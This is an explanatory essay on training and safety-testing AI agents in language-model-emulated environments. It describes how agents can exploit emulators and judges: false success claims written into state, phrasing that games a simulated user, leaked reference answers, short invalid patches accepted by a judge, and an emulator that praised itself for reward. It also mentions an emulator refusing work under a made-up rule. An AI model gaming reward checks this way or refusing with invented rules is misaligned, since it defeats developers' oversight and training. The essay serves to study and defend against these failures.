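The formula is also quite pessimistic. A stored time that is always one second off makes the error 1, even though no agent would notice. In two of the paper's small examples, where the highest possible score is 10, the worst-case errors are 0.81 and 0.64. The formula allows reversals of up to about 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest that occur are 0.66 and 4.35.

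A tolerance of 1 also means little for an agent that gets a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each attempt, because its score can't differ by more than 1 anyway. A simpler calculation suits such agents better. If each transition has at most a 1% chance of differing from the real one, the chance that anything differs over 40 commands is at most

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the agent's success rate in the emulator is within 33 percentage points of its real success rate. With errors of at most 0.1%, it is within 4 points. If an agent relies on a call that the emulator always gets wrong, there is no guarantee at all, but agents that never use that call are unaffected.

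### From the theorem to a shell

The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will lead to it. For the agent with two habits, training in the emulator would strengthen retrying about three times as much as checking, because the emulator rewards that mix most. On the real machine, checking and retrying would then each add 3 points, so the agent would improve in both environments even though a reversal was possible from the start.

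This may be why agents trained in emulators often improve on real tasks. The danger probably grows later in training, once the agent has made most of the changes that help in both environments. The emulator may then still reward changes that do harm on the real machine. If so, short training runs would tend to make emulators look safer than they are.

The proofs also assume a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. A shell agent sees only the replies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves such cases to future work. Applying the safe horizon to an emulated shell is harder still, because a developer would have to decide which transcripts from the emulator correspond to which states of a real disk before measuring the error.

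The theorem also requires an open subset, so the policies a language model can represent would have to include every policy close to a given one. They don't, because a model has billions of weights but there are vastly more possible transcripts, and changing the weights can't adjust the agent's behaviour separately for each transcript. Part of the argument probably still applies. If a small change to the weights helps on the real machine and hurts in the emulator, the agents before and after the change are still a reversed pair.

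The theorem also applies to imperfect copies that don't use language models, such as a container that differs from the customer's server or a program that imitates an airline's database.

In an early experiment from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber showed that agents can find the errors in such copies. Researchers had written about exploiting learned models before, but the phrase "model exploitation" caught on only after that work and a paper by Janner and colleagues a year later. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to stop the fireballs without being told that the imitation had flaws, in a game where the player can do little except move left or right. An agent in an emulated shell can type anything, so it can try far more during training.

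## Exploits that work through the emulator's reading of text

When an agent types a command in a container, a program called a parser splits the text into a command name, options and file names according to fixed rules. If the agent adds a remark to a delete command saying that an administrator has approved it, the parser either ignores the remark as a comment or reports an error because the remark doesn't fit the rules. In an emulator, the same text goes to a language model. The model was trained on writing in which such remarks matter, so the remark may change its reply.

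In a related problem, which security researchers call prompt injection, a language model follows instructions in a web page or document when it should only process the text. The agent is usually the victim, but here the emulator can be, because it reads text that the agent writes.

*PhGPO* (2026), which trains agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, gives its emulator a prompt containing the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments that the agent wrote and a history of recent calls. Ordinary code removes completion markers from that history. A filter like this can catch a fixed marker, but not every sentence that means the same thing.

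An agent could exploit the emulator's reading of text by claiming false results for its actions, settling on phrasing that tends to get good replies, or drawing out information that the emulator has but the agent shouldn't see. It could do any of these without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever came before a high reward, whether that was a command or a phrase.

### Claims that become part of the state

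If an emulator keeps its state in the transcript, the agent writes part of the simulated computer's memory. The emulator can't ignore everything the agent writes, because some of it has to become state. Suppose the agent runs `echo "backup complete" > status.txt` without ever having run a backup. The emulator should return "backup complete" if the agent later prints the file, but an empty list if the agent lists the backup folder.

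A real computer gets both replies right without understanding the words. An emulator has to treat the words as the contents of a file, not as evidence of anything else. That's easy two commands later, but probably much harder after a hundred.

Emulators sometimes accept input because it sounds reasonable, as with the unsupported `put` command in ALFWorld. The command made the agent's intention clear, and the emulator wrote the result that would normally follow. This looks like an accident rather than something the agent had learned to do.

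Emulators also make the opposite mistake. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was supposedly already complete. In both errors, the emulator outputs what usually happens instead of what the environment's rules imply. A false claim is therefore most likely to work when it describes the normal outcome, which for most commands is success.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make claims of this kind when a language model awards the score. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the emulator learned during its own training to praise itself with remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

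### Phrasing that works on one simulated user

Phrasing can be an exploit even if everything the agent writes is true. Suppose an emulated booking tool accepts one wording of a request 50% of the time and another 60% of the time, although the real tool would treat them identically. Over 10,000 attempts split evenly between the two, the second wording succeeds 500 more times, so training will favour it.

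The best evidence that something like this happens comes from a March 2026 experiment with a simulated user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks such as booking a business trip within a company's travel policy. The tools are real code working on a database that rejects any change that breaks the policy. The reward is also code, which compares the database with the correct final version. Only the user is a language model, which answers the agent's questions based on a prompt that describes what the user wants, without tool names or internal identifiers.

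This setup rules out the crudest exploits. The agent can't use persuasive wording to get a forbidden booking into the database, and it gets no credit for telling the user that everything is done if the database is wrong. It could still get more help from the user, perhaps by phrasing a question so that the user lists every requirement at once.

Zeng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on a subset of the tasks, without the imitation stage that they normally use first. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in another. At 0.1, the user answers the same message in nearly the same way every time, because the lower temperature strongly favors the most likely words. If two possible next words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at 1.0, they have probabilities of about 98% and 2% at 0.1, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth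 power.

They then tested the agents on τ²-bench at different points in training. One set of tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 to play the user, and the other used GPT-4.1, which neither agent had practised with.

| | Trained with the user at 0.1 | Trained with the user at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user | Stays high | No decline |
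| Tested with GPT-4.1 as the user | Rises, then falls, sharply so on retail tasks after about step 600 to 700 | Stable or improving, and eventually ahead |

A developer who chose between the agents by their training reward would have picked the one that ended up worse with GPT-4.1. Testing with DeepSeek-V3.2 wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the agent's score with that user never fell.

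Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasing that draws extra hints or favourable responses from DeepSeek-V3.2. This is plausible, but they infer it from the curves and don't show a transcript in which a particular phrase has that effect. Ordinary overfitting could produce similar curves, since an agent that practises with one very predictable customer may get worse at dealing with others. The experiment shows that habits learned with one simulated user did harm with another, GPT-4.1, but it didn't test the agent with real people.

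The experiment also raises the question of whether LOGIGEN's main result depends on which model plays the user. The best agent solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and that test. The agent may well do as well with other users, because training used a temperature of 1.0, which held up better in the experiment. But according to the team's findings, checking this requires a test with a different user from the one in training.

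### From simulated users to emulated tools

An agent has less room to do this with an emulated tool than with a simulated user. Real customers volunteer information and change their minds, so a wide range of replies is realistic. A file listing has one right answer, and most API calls have fixed fields. An emulator trained on recorded output is probably harder to steer than a chat model playing a customer, because its training penalizes replies that differ from the recording. Many calls still contain free text, including search queries, messages and whole programs.

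An agent can gain much more by exploiting an emulated tool than a simulated user. LOGIGEN's simulated user couldn't change the database, so the agent still had to complete the task. An emulated booking tool, by contrast, determines whether the booking went through. If some phrasing makes it report success when the real tool would refuse, the agent can skip the work, and a judge that reads only the transcript may reward it.

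If predictability makes exploitation easier, emulators that run at very low temperatures are a concern. Sun and colleagues ran theirs at temperature 0 throughout reinforcement learning, which makes it more predictable than LOGIGEN's simulated user, which ran at 0.1. Their agent still improved slightly in real containers, so any bad habits it picked up didn't outweigh what it learned. Real code also handled the files, so the agent had fewer emulated replies to exploit.

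### Answers in the emulator's prompt

An emulator's prompt often contains information that the agent is supposed to work out. The prompt for SWE-World's transition model includes the correct repair, because comparing the agent's repair with it makes it easier to predict whether the tests will pass. The prompt also includes an analysis of the bug, which GLM-4.6 wrote with access to the correct repair and the tests. If the agent's repair is functionally equivalent to the correct one, the emulator is instructed to produce the correct one's output.

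Sun and colleagues describe the correct repair as strictly hidden from the agent. It never appears in the agent's prompt, but the emulator has it in context, and the agent reads the emulator's output. The published emulator prompt includes instructions to produce realistic output that follows the code and to write nothing outside the JSON object, but no instruction to keep the repair secret. The same prompt also contains the agent's script, including any comments, so the emulator might respond to a question written in a comment.

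Real containers can hold hidden answers too. A software project's version history may contain the fix, so Sun and colleagues block commands such as `git log` and `git show` in their tests. A designer can also delete the history. An emulator has no equivalent command to block, because any reply could reveal part of the answer.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains its search emulator on sessions that each include the question the agent is trying to answer, the reference answer and an instruction not to leak that answer. The emulator needs the reference answer because the scoring rubric gives a search reply zero for factuality if it contradicts that answer. Its replies therefore have to agree with the answer without stating it.

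The Qwen team gives an example in which the emulator manages this. The agent's query is unrelated to the answer, and the emulator identifies the mismatch in its reasoning and avoids accidentally including the answer in the search results. This is harder when a query comes close to the answer, because a realistic page of results would contain at least part of the answer, and it's hard to say where a useful result becomes a leak.

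*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports no leakage rate in its main results, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure leakage either. A basic measurement would be fairly simple. Software could search the emulator's replies for the reference answer, or for distinctive lines of the correct repair, and count how often they appear before the agent has found them. This would miss paraphrased hints but catch the worst cases.

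The Qwen team discusses the risk in connection with its tool-server experiments, in which the emulator's instructions include the final state that a successful attempt should reach. The team argues that testing the agents on different tasks in real environments eliminates the concern. Those tests show that the agents learned something useful, since they used no emulator that could leak information, but they don't show how many successes in training came from leaks or whether the agents would have learned more without them.

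SWE-World's results provide a rough check on whether the emulator leaks repairs when the agent isn't trying to get them. An agent fixed fewer bugs with the best emulator than with real execution. If the emulator had regularly leaked the repair, the agent should have fixed more, unless the emulator's other errors outweighed the benefit. But this agent hadn't trained against the emulator, so it had no chance to learn which scripts produce useful hints.

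The clearest published leak is the hint about the lunch break from the office emulator that Li and colleagues used. They had told the emulator to explain failures, so they had more or less requested the hint. Their customer-service emulator reuses results from a reference conversation, so a well-chosen call may also reveal how someone handled a similar task.

### Can a policy predict its simulator?

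The most direct evidence against this kind of exploitation comes from a study of loopholes in laws and regulations, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026). Its 72 simulated settings include drug patents, credit cards and airline tickets. In each one, a model reads the regulations and a list of what earns points, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. A simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies which of a fixed list of actions the plan contains, estimates the consequences from written rules and adds up the points. The model that writes the plan has no access to the list of actions or the rules about consequences.

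Claiming good outcomes in the wording of a plan looks like an obvious way to cheat here. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets ends with the claim that the traveller "achieves a high-reward score through significant financial savings and a safe arrival". Both outcomes earn points in that setting, but the simulator should work them out from the actions. The step that adds up the points receives the estimated consequences and not the plan, which should limit the effect of such claims, but the step that produces the estimates does receive them.

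Liu, Mou and colleagues asked human annotators to review a sample of the actions that the simulator had picked out, and the annotators accepted 89.8% as reasonable readings of the plans. The team also tested whether the policy could predict which plan in each of 441 matched pairs the simulator would score higher. It couldn't do so reliably, and they take this as evidence that the policy was exploiting the regulations and not tendencies in the simulator's scoring.

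The pair test is useful, but it can't settle the question. A policy that only guessed would get about 50% of 441 pairs right, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The test would probably detect a policy that was right 57% of the time but could easily miss one right 52% of the time. More importantly, an agent doesn't have to predict a simulator to exploit it. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to stop the fireballs, though it couldn't have answered a question about them. Similarly, training makes successful phrases more likely whether or not the model can recognize them when it compares two plans.

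The human check also leaves some room for exploitation. If the simulator misread one plan in ten, about 47% of the groups of six plans that the policy writes would contain at least one misread plan. Training favours the highest-scoring plans in each group, so it would tend to reinforce misreadings that raise a score. The annotators also judged only the choice of actions, not the estimated consequences. In the social-media setting, which awards one point per 1,000 views, the simulator has to estimate the number of views from a written plan.

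The content of the plans is perhaps better evidence. In the 32 settings based on real regulations, about 91% of the trained model's plans matched a loophole that the authorities later closed. Gemini 3 Flash did the matching, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. Plans that worked only because of their wording wouldn't usually match real loopholes. But about 84% of the untrained model's plans also matched, so what training rewarded doesn't explain most of the matches.

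Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and later plans had to comply. When the team extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, later plans often kept the same loophole but used wording that sounded more compliant with the new rules. The new wording mostly failed to get them through. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the settings, and 17% passed in the fifth.

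In all of this, the simulator reads one finished plan. But an agent using an emulated shell gets a reply after every command, so it can try a phrase, see what happens and adjust within the same attempt.

### Few direct demonstrations

Direct demonstrations of agents manipulating emulated tools are very rare. LOGIGEN is the closest case, but it involves a simulated user. There seems to be no published transcript of an agent that learned through training to write text that makes an emulated shell or API return false information.

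Such exploits may be rare, but most training runs would be unlikely to reveal them. LOGIGEN's losses on retail tasks began after around step 600, while reinforcement learning in Simia lasted only 64 steps. The amount of practice per step varies between studies, but the gap is wide enough that short runs may end before the problem starts.

Detecting these exploits also takes a lot of work, because someone has to carry out the same actions on a real system to recognize a false success. Reading transcripts takes less work but may not help much. If a polite phrase raises an emulated tool's acceptance rate from 50% to 60%, no single transcript looks wrong, and the effect appears only when someone compares hundreds of attempts with and without the phrase.

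## When a language model also awards the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In an executable environment, a program can usually compute the score from the state the agent left behind. LOGIGEN's reward code, for example, compares the final database with the correct one. An emulated airline desk has no database, only a transcript that includes the emulator's reply that a booking changed. A program could search the transcript for that confirmation, but the confirmation may be wrong. Someone has to read the session and decide whether the agent did the job. A training run can produce many thousands of sessions, so the reader is usually a language model, called a judge.

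*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists two alternatives to a judge. A program can compare the agent's final answer with a stored one, or it can run what the agent wrote, as unit tests do. Stored answers still work in an emulator when the task is a question with one right answer. Running what the agent wrote requires a working computer, and even SWE-World, which keeps real files, can't run a project's tests.

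Some judges get much more information than others. In Simia, the judge for office tasks gets only the session history, while the judge for customer service tasks also gets the company's rules. Each emulated OpenClaw task in *Qwen-AgentWorld* comes with a list of conditions that should hold at the end. SWE-World's judge gets the correct repair and the test code. This difference matters because a judge can catch mistakes in the emulator's replies only by comparing them with something the emulator didn't write.

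On a real computer, a judge can also inspect the computer's state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProRe, a system that breaks the judgement into small checks and runs them in the live environment. In an emulator, such a check would produce another emulated reply, which would probably repeat any earlier mistake.

### One model in both roles

In Simia's reinforcement learning, o4-mini writes the environment's replies and then judges whether the agent succeeded. Suppose the agent has to add a meeting to a colleague's calendar but writes the date in a format that the real calendar program rejects. As the emulator, o4-mini can infer the intended date and may reply that the meeting was added. As the judge, it then reads a sensible request followed by a confirmation and gives a reward of 1, even though the real program would not have added the meeting.

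The office judge's prompt includes an instruction not to accept an attempt merely because the agent claimed to have finished. That guards against false claims by the agent, but in this example the false claim comes from the environment, whose output a judge would normally treat as evidence. The task's test data is in the office emulator's prompt but not in the judge's, so the judge can't notice when the emulator has misread it.

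Suppose the emulator wrongly confirms success in 5% of attempts. A checker that could inspect a real calendar, and missed one in ten of these errors, would wrongly reward 0.5% of attempts. A judge that sees only the transcript can't check the confirmation, so it might reward nearly all of the 5%. Using a different model as the judge would help where o4-mini is wrong about how calendars work, since another model may not make the same mistake, but it would still be reading the same false confirmation.

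The emulator and the judge can also fail together by withholding reward from a good attempt. If the emulator refuses a legitimate action because of a made-up rule, the judge scores the attempt as a failure. This wastes good attempts, but it gives the agent less to exploit than undeserved reward does.

Li and colleagues don't report how often o4-mini's verdicts matched OfficeBench's own checks, though replaying the agent's actions in the real applications would show this. Their agents improved slightly on real benchmarks, so shared errors can't have dominated the training, at least over 64 steps.

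### A judge that imitates a test run

SWE-World uses one model to emulate the environment and another to judge the agent's work. For each final patch (the agent's changes to the code), the judge writes a report predicting the result of each test, then gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

In the repair tasks that Sun and colleagues collected, a patch has to pass every test, on average about 2 that the bug breaks and 42 that check things that already work. If the judge predicted each test correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would accept only about 64% of correct patches (0.99⁴⁴). Real errors aren't independent, because most of the 42 tests have little to do with the patch, but one misjudged test is still enough to reverse the verdict. The agent also has no chance to recover from a wrong reward, as it might from a slightly wrong error message in the middle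 of a session.

That is probably why reasoning helped the judge so much more than it helped the emulator. Sun and colleagues trained two judges on 4,000 examples each and compared their verdicts with real test runs. The judge that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict had an accuracy of 0.712, and the one that went straight to the report had 0.578. The fully trained judges had more examples, and two general models with only a prompt did about as well:

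| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 0.740 | 0.709 | 89% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 0.768 | 0.763 | 84% | 31% |
| Trained, 32 billion parameters | 0.754 | 0.779 | 77% | 27% |
| Trained, 72 billion parameters | 0.770 | 0.780 | 81% | 27% |

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, so 22 of every 100 patches the best judge accepted were wrong. The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the other three. The same columns imply that about 55% of the patches in this test were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have had an accuracy of about 0.55. If the smaller comparison used the same patches, the judge with an accuracy of 0.578 was hardly better than that.

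### Collapse after step 20

Sun and colleagues then trained agents against a judge that reasons and a judge that doesn't. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily and the agent's sessions became slightly shorter. With the non-reasoning judge, the sessions shortened sharply after step 20 because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the judge marked as correct.

Each step in the main run used 128 attempts, four at each of 32 tasks. If the other run had the same settings, the agent needed only about 2,560 attempts to find the weakness. The losses in LOGIGEN took far more steps to appear. A judge is probably easier to exploit than a simulated user, because the agent can earn the whole reward by fooling the judge once, at the end of a session.

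This is the clearest published case of an agent exploiting a model inside an emulated environment, though it is only one run. Sun and colleagues blame the judge's low precision, which is plausible, but they don't say whether this was the judge that scored 0.578 or how many patches were invalid. The comparison also doesn't show how good a judge has to be. The main run didn't collapse, even though it used the 32-billion-parameter judge from the table, which accepts about a quarter of bad patches.

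### Why a judge's accuracy can mislead

Suppose an agent investigates each bug properly and fixes half of them. The judge accepts 80% of its good patches and 20% of its bad ones. Suppose the agent can also skip the investigation and submit a short patch that looks finished. Such patches rarely work, but the judge accepts 70% of the bad ones, for an average reward of

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.71

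| | Proper repair | Quick patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that work | 50% | 5% |
| Good patches accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Bad patches accepted | 20% | 70% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Accepted patches that work | 80% | 6% |

The judge has reversed the ranking of the two styles, even if the emulated environment made no mistakes. Group Relative Policy Optimization would then train the agent toward quick patches instead of proper repairs. In a large group made up almost entirely of proper repairs, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a quick patch gets an average advantage of about +0.41, while proper repairs average zero.

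A test of the judge would probably not reveal this, because if one attempt in a hundred is a quick patch, the judge's overall accuracy only falls from 80% to 79.5%. In this example, an agent that worked properly would have to fix 84% of the bugs to earn as much reward as one that used quick patches. Quick patches earn more reward here whenever the judge accepts more than about 48% of the bad ones.

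Precision has a similar weakness, because it depends on the agent as well as the judge. The 0.780 figure comes from a test in which about 55% of patches were correct. If only 10% of an agent's patches were correct and the judge's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.25.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a small real case involving agents that revise themselves to raise a judge's score. One revision raised the score purely by changing the wording, without making the agent any more precise at finding defects. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories that the developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

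### Random errors do much less harm

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning copes well with noisy rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on tasks with unit tests and deliberately introduced errors into the verdicts. The best test score during training was 0.892 when the verdicts rejected 5% of good answers and accepted 5% of bad ones, and 0.869 when both error rates were 30%.

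The experiment used one random seed, and the differences are small throughout. The best score was still 0.781 with both rates at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Much of that score presumably came from what the model could already do, so noise had little room to lower the score.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the theory for error rates that stay fixed. After Group Relative Policy Optimization scales the rewards, the average gap between the advantages of good and bad answers is

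(1 − δ_FP − δ_FN) ÷ σ

Here δ_FP is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, δ_FN is the share of good answers that it rejects, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the proper repairs in the example, the gap is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. The agent still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Learning reverses only when the judge accepts bad answers more often than good ones.

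The judge in the example never does that. It accepts 80% of good patches in both styles, but only 20% of bad patches in one style and 70% of bad quick patches. If the agent kept to either style, training would improve it. Training goes wrong because the judge's error rates differ between the styles and the agent can choose its style. The judge also gets worse overall as quick patches become more common. Once they make up half of all attempts, it accepts 53% of all bad patches instead of 20%.

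Results on random noise show that a judge can make many mistakes without ruining the training, but they don't cover mistakes that an agent can produce on purpose or that training can make more common without any intent. One response is to keep retraining the judge on the agent's latest attempts, as the WebRL system does. This requires knowing which attempts really succeeded, but nobody knows this in a purely emulated environment. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes keeping judges robust during long training as an open problem.

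### Picking a winner and training an agent

Judges can also pick the best of several finished attempts. In SWE-World, letting the 32-billion-parameter judge choose among eight attempts raised the share of bugs fixed from 55.0% to 68.2%. A judge that is this useful for choosing may still be unsafe to use for training.

A judge that is good at choosing between solutions can still be a poor source of reward for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges that were almost equally good at choosing, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The agents worked in real containers, so the collapse wasn't caused by a simulated environment.

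To choose among attempts, a judge only needs to give a good patch the top score, but training uses the scores of all the attempts. The judge behind the collapse often gave good patches low scores and bad patches high ones. Its scores were also poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match the real chance of success. If patches scored 0.9 work only 60% of the time, rather than about 90%, the agent learns to value them too highly. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent scored 15.0 after training with a poorly calibrated judge and 31.3 after training with a good one.

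Adding real tests helped further. An agent trained with tests alone fixed 51.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained with tests and a good judge fixed 54.8%. The judge gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, and a patch that passes the tests gets an extra point. A failing patch therefore can't earn more than a passing one, as it could in an environment without real tests.

### An emulator that praised itself

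The same problem can occur when a judge helps to train the emulator itself. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to praise itself in its predicted replies and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. Both habits raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

The Qwen team took three countermeasures. One was the nine-to-one mix of the judge's score with a program's verdict. The judge's average score, from 1 to 5, becomes a reward from 5 to 25, and the program gives either 0 or 25. Suppose an accurate reply gets an average of 3 from the judge, and an inaccurate one with added praise gets 4. If the mix is a simple weighted average, the rewards are

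accurate: 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16

inaccurate with praise: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18

The inaccurate reply still gets the higher reward. At this weight, the program's score can outweigh only small gains from praise, and only on problems that have a check. The program may also fail to penalize praise if the reply is otherwise correct.

Another countermeasure was to tell the judge which parts of a reply must match exactly. If the agent prints a file, the reply should contain only the file, so added praise earns no credit. This seems the most direct remedy, but it works less well where a real tool would write free text. Many real tools report that an operation succeeded, and a judge can't easily tell a realistic confirmation from a flattering one.

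The team also gave the judge only the predicted reply, so any praise in the emulator's reasoning has no effect. But the emulator had put praise in the predicted replies themselves, which the judge still receives.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't report how common the praise was before or after these changes, and the team didn't test each measure separately. The best available evidence is a separate set of checks by programs, which the team ran on the finished emulator and on the model it started from:

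| Larger emulator | Judge's score, before and after training | Program checks passed, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| All seven environments | 54.7 → 58.7 | 60.0% → 67.1% |
| Web search only | 30.8 → 37.8 | 63.5% → 59.0% |

The overall rise in both measures suggests that most of the improvement was real. For web search, the judge's score rose while the program checks fell, as one would expect if the emulator had learned to raise the judge's score without improving. This isn't proof, because the search checks measure whether the emulator follows special instructions and stays consistent over long sessions, not whether its search results are accurate, and the smaller emulator improved on both measures for search. However, the team kept only program checks that agreed with a judge, so the checks may miss some of the errors the judge misses.

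The team tried two rewards that might have given less opportunity for praise. In one, a judge chose which was closer to the real reply, the new prediction or the original model's. In the other, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training was slow with the closeness test and barely worked with the realism test, partly because the judge often rejected predictions nearly identical to the real reply.

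Any praise that remains could also affect agents that train in the emulator. If an agent's call should have failed but the emulator replies that everything went through correctly, the agent's judge may take that as evidence of success. A habit that the emulator learned because its own judge rewarded it would then mislead the agent's judge too. Nobody has reported this happening, and agents trained with Qwen-AgentWorld did improve on real tasks.

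## Emulated tools in safety testing

A safety test in an emulator is much like a training attempt, except that it doesn't change the agent. If the emulator wrongly accepts a certain phrase, a test records one misleading result, but training can make the agent use that phrase in every session. The main concern in testing is whether the agent would behave the same way on a real system.

An inaccurate emulator can be good enough for safety testing. If an agent reads a colleague's private messages in an emulated mailbox, wrong timestamps hardly matter, provided the agent would have opened the real messages too. Even a very accurate emulator can fail, for example if the agent realizes it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

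*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents an emulated safety test and warns against training agents in it, because they might learn to hack the reward. The test would then no longer be useful, since a good score could come from practice.

### From scenario to verdict

HAICOSYSTEM has 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. In one, an AI agent manages a smart home, and smoke starts coming from the kitchen while the user is standing there. The user wants to convince the agent that there is no fire. Each scenario has a checklist of good outcomes, such as keeping the house undamaged, and bad ones, such as calling the fire department for no reason.

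In Zhou and colleagues' sandbox, one language model plays the user and another emulates the tools. The agent doesn't know the user's goal, the user doesn't see the tools' replies, and only the evaluator sees its checklist. If the agent checks a smoke detector, the emulator makes up a reading. The emulator has instructions for each scenario. Without them, it might report a normal kitchen and leave nothing to test. The use of a language model to emulate tools, and some of the tools themselves, came from the earlier sandbox ToolEmu.

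After each session, the evaluator reads it and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of five kinds of risk: those on the checklist, and operational, content, societal and legal risks. A session counts as risky if any verdict is yes. Zhou and colleagues ran every scenario with five different simulated users, which gave 660 sessions for each of 12 models. They found safety risks in 62% of sessions overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 49% to 71%.

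These figures aren't estimates of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the scenarios are deliberately dangerous and some of the users are malicious. The rule for combining verdicts also pushes the figures up. If the evaluator wrongly raised each of the five flags in 3% of harmless sessions, and the errors were independent, it would label 14% of harmless sessions risky.

Zhou and colleagues had people check samples of 100 sessions. The simulated users were believable in 92% of sessions, and the emulated tools made no critical errors in 94%. Compared with domain experts, the evaluator was 90% accurate at identifying risks. If 6% of sessions contained a critical tool error, about 40 sessions per model would be affected. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, but far too few to explain a rate of 62%.

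The 94% figure may be too high. Some of the tools, such as traffic control systems, have no public API, so a reviewer could only look for replies that seemed wrong. GPT-4o played the user, emulated the tools and evaluated the sessions, so it may have accepted its own mistakes. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same overall trends when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user and evaluated the sessions.

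### Emulators that look for trouble

Many situations that worry safety researchers are rare. Suppose an agent comes across evidence of fraud in one session out of 10,000. A tester who only watched ordinary sessions would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With an emulator, the tester can put the evidence in the first file the agent opens.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this kind of test. A tester writes a short instruction describing the situation or behaviour of interest, and a language model called the auditor makes up everything else. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), this includes the user's messages, the tool definitions and the tools' replies. The auditor is therefore an adversarial emulator, which simulates the computer while trying to draw out bad behaviour. It can also rewind the conversation and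 try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The version in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 instructions. The team ran each instruction with two auditors and had three models judge every transcript, which produced 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It works in four stages. It first analyses a description of the behaviour, then generates scenarios that might produce it. Next, a model simulates the user and the tools while trying to elicit the behaviour. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

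Gupta and colleagues compared several judges with their own labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the labels most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They also gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from normal models. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as much as the instructed one.

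The choice of model for the third stage made a large difference. One of the odd behaviours was becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. The normal and instructed models differed by about one point on this behaviour when GPT-5 played the user and tools, and by about six when other models did. An unsafe agent can therefore get a low score because the emulator was bad at creating the right conditions.

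Scores from steered tests are also easy to misread as real-world rates. The chance of harm in an ordinary session is

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(harm, given the situation)

A steered test can estimate only how often an agent misbehaves once a given situation arises. If an agent misuses evidence of fraud in 20% of tests, and such evidence turns up in one real session in 10,000, the overall rate is one in 50,000 sessions.

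Rewinding complicates even that estimate. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) let Petri's auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30. A typical audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had eight branches. If an agent misbehaved in 5% of branches, independently, about 34% of audits with eight branches would contain at least one instance of misbehavior. Rewinding is useful for finding out what an agent can do, but the 34% depends on how many branches the auditor tried.

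### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm occurs when the emulator reports a harm that the real tool would have blocked. In one HAICOSYSTEM session, an agent prescribes a controlled medication at the user's request without verifying anything. Suppose the real prescribing system rejects such orders without a doctor's signature. An emulator without that rule in its prompt may reply that the order has gone through, and the evaluator then records a dangerous prescription that the real system would have rejected.

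The result still has some value, because the agent did try to prescribe the drug. The alarm is more clearly false if the agent was relying on the real system to block the action. For example, an agent might submit a large payment because it has read in the bank's documentation that a manager must approve the payment before it is sent. If the emulator replies "payment sent", a routine request for approval looks like an unauthorized transfer.

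False reassurance is the opposite error, where the emulator leaves out a harmful side effect. Suppose an agent tidying up a company's user accounts deletes one that nobody has logged into for a year. On the real system, the nightly database backup runs under that account, so the backups stop. The emulator correctly reports that the account is gone, but nothing in its prompt links the account to the backups, so the judge rates the agent's work as good. Omissions like this are probably common, since Liu and colleagues found that leading models usually got the state wrong when one call changed several things.

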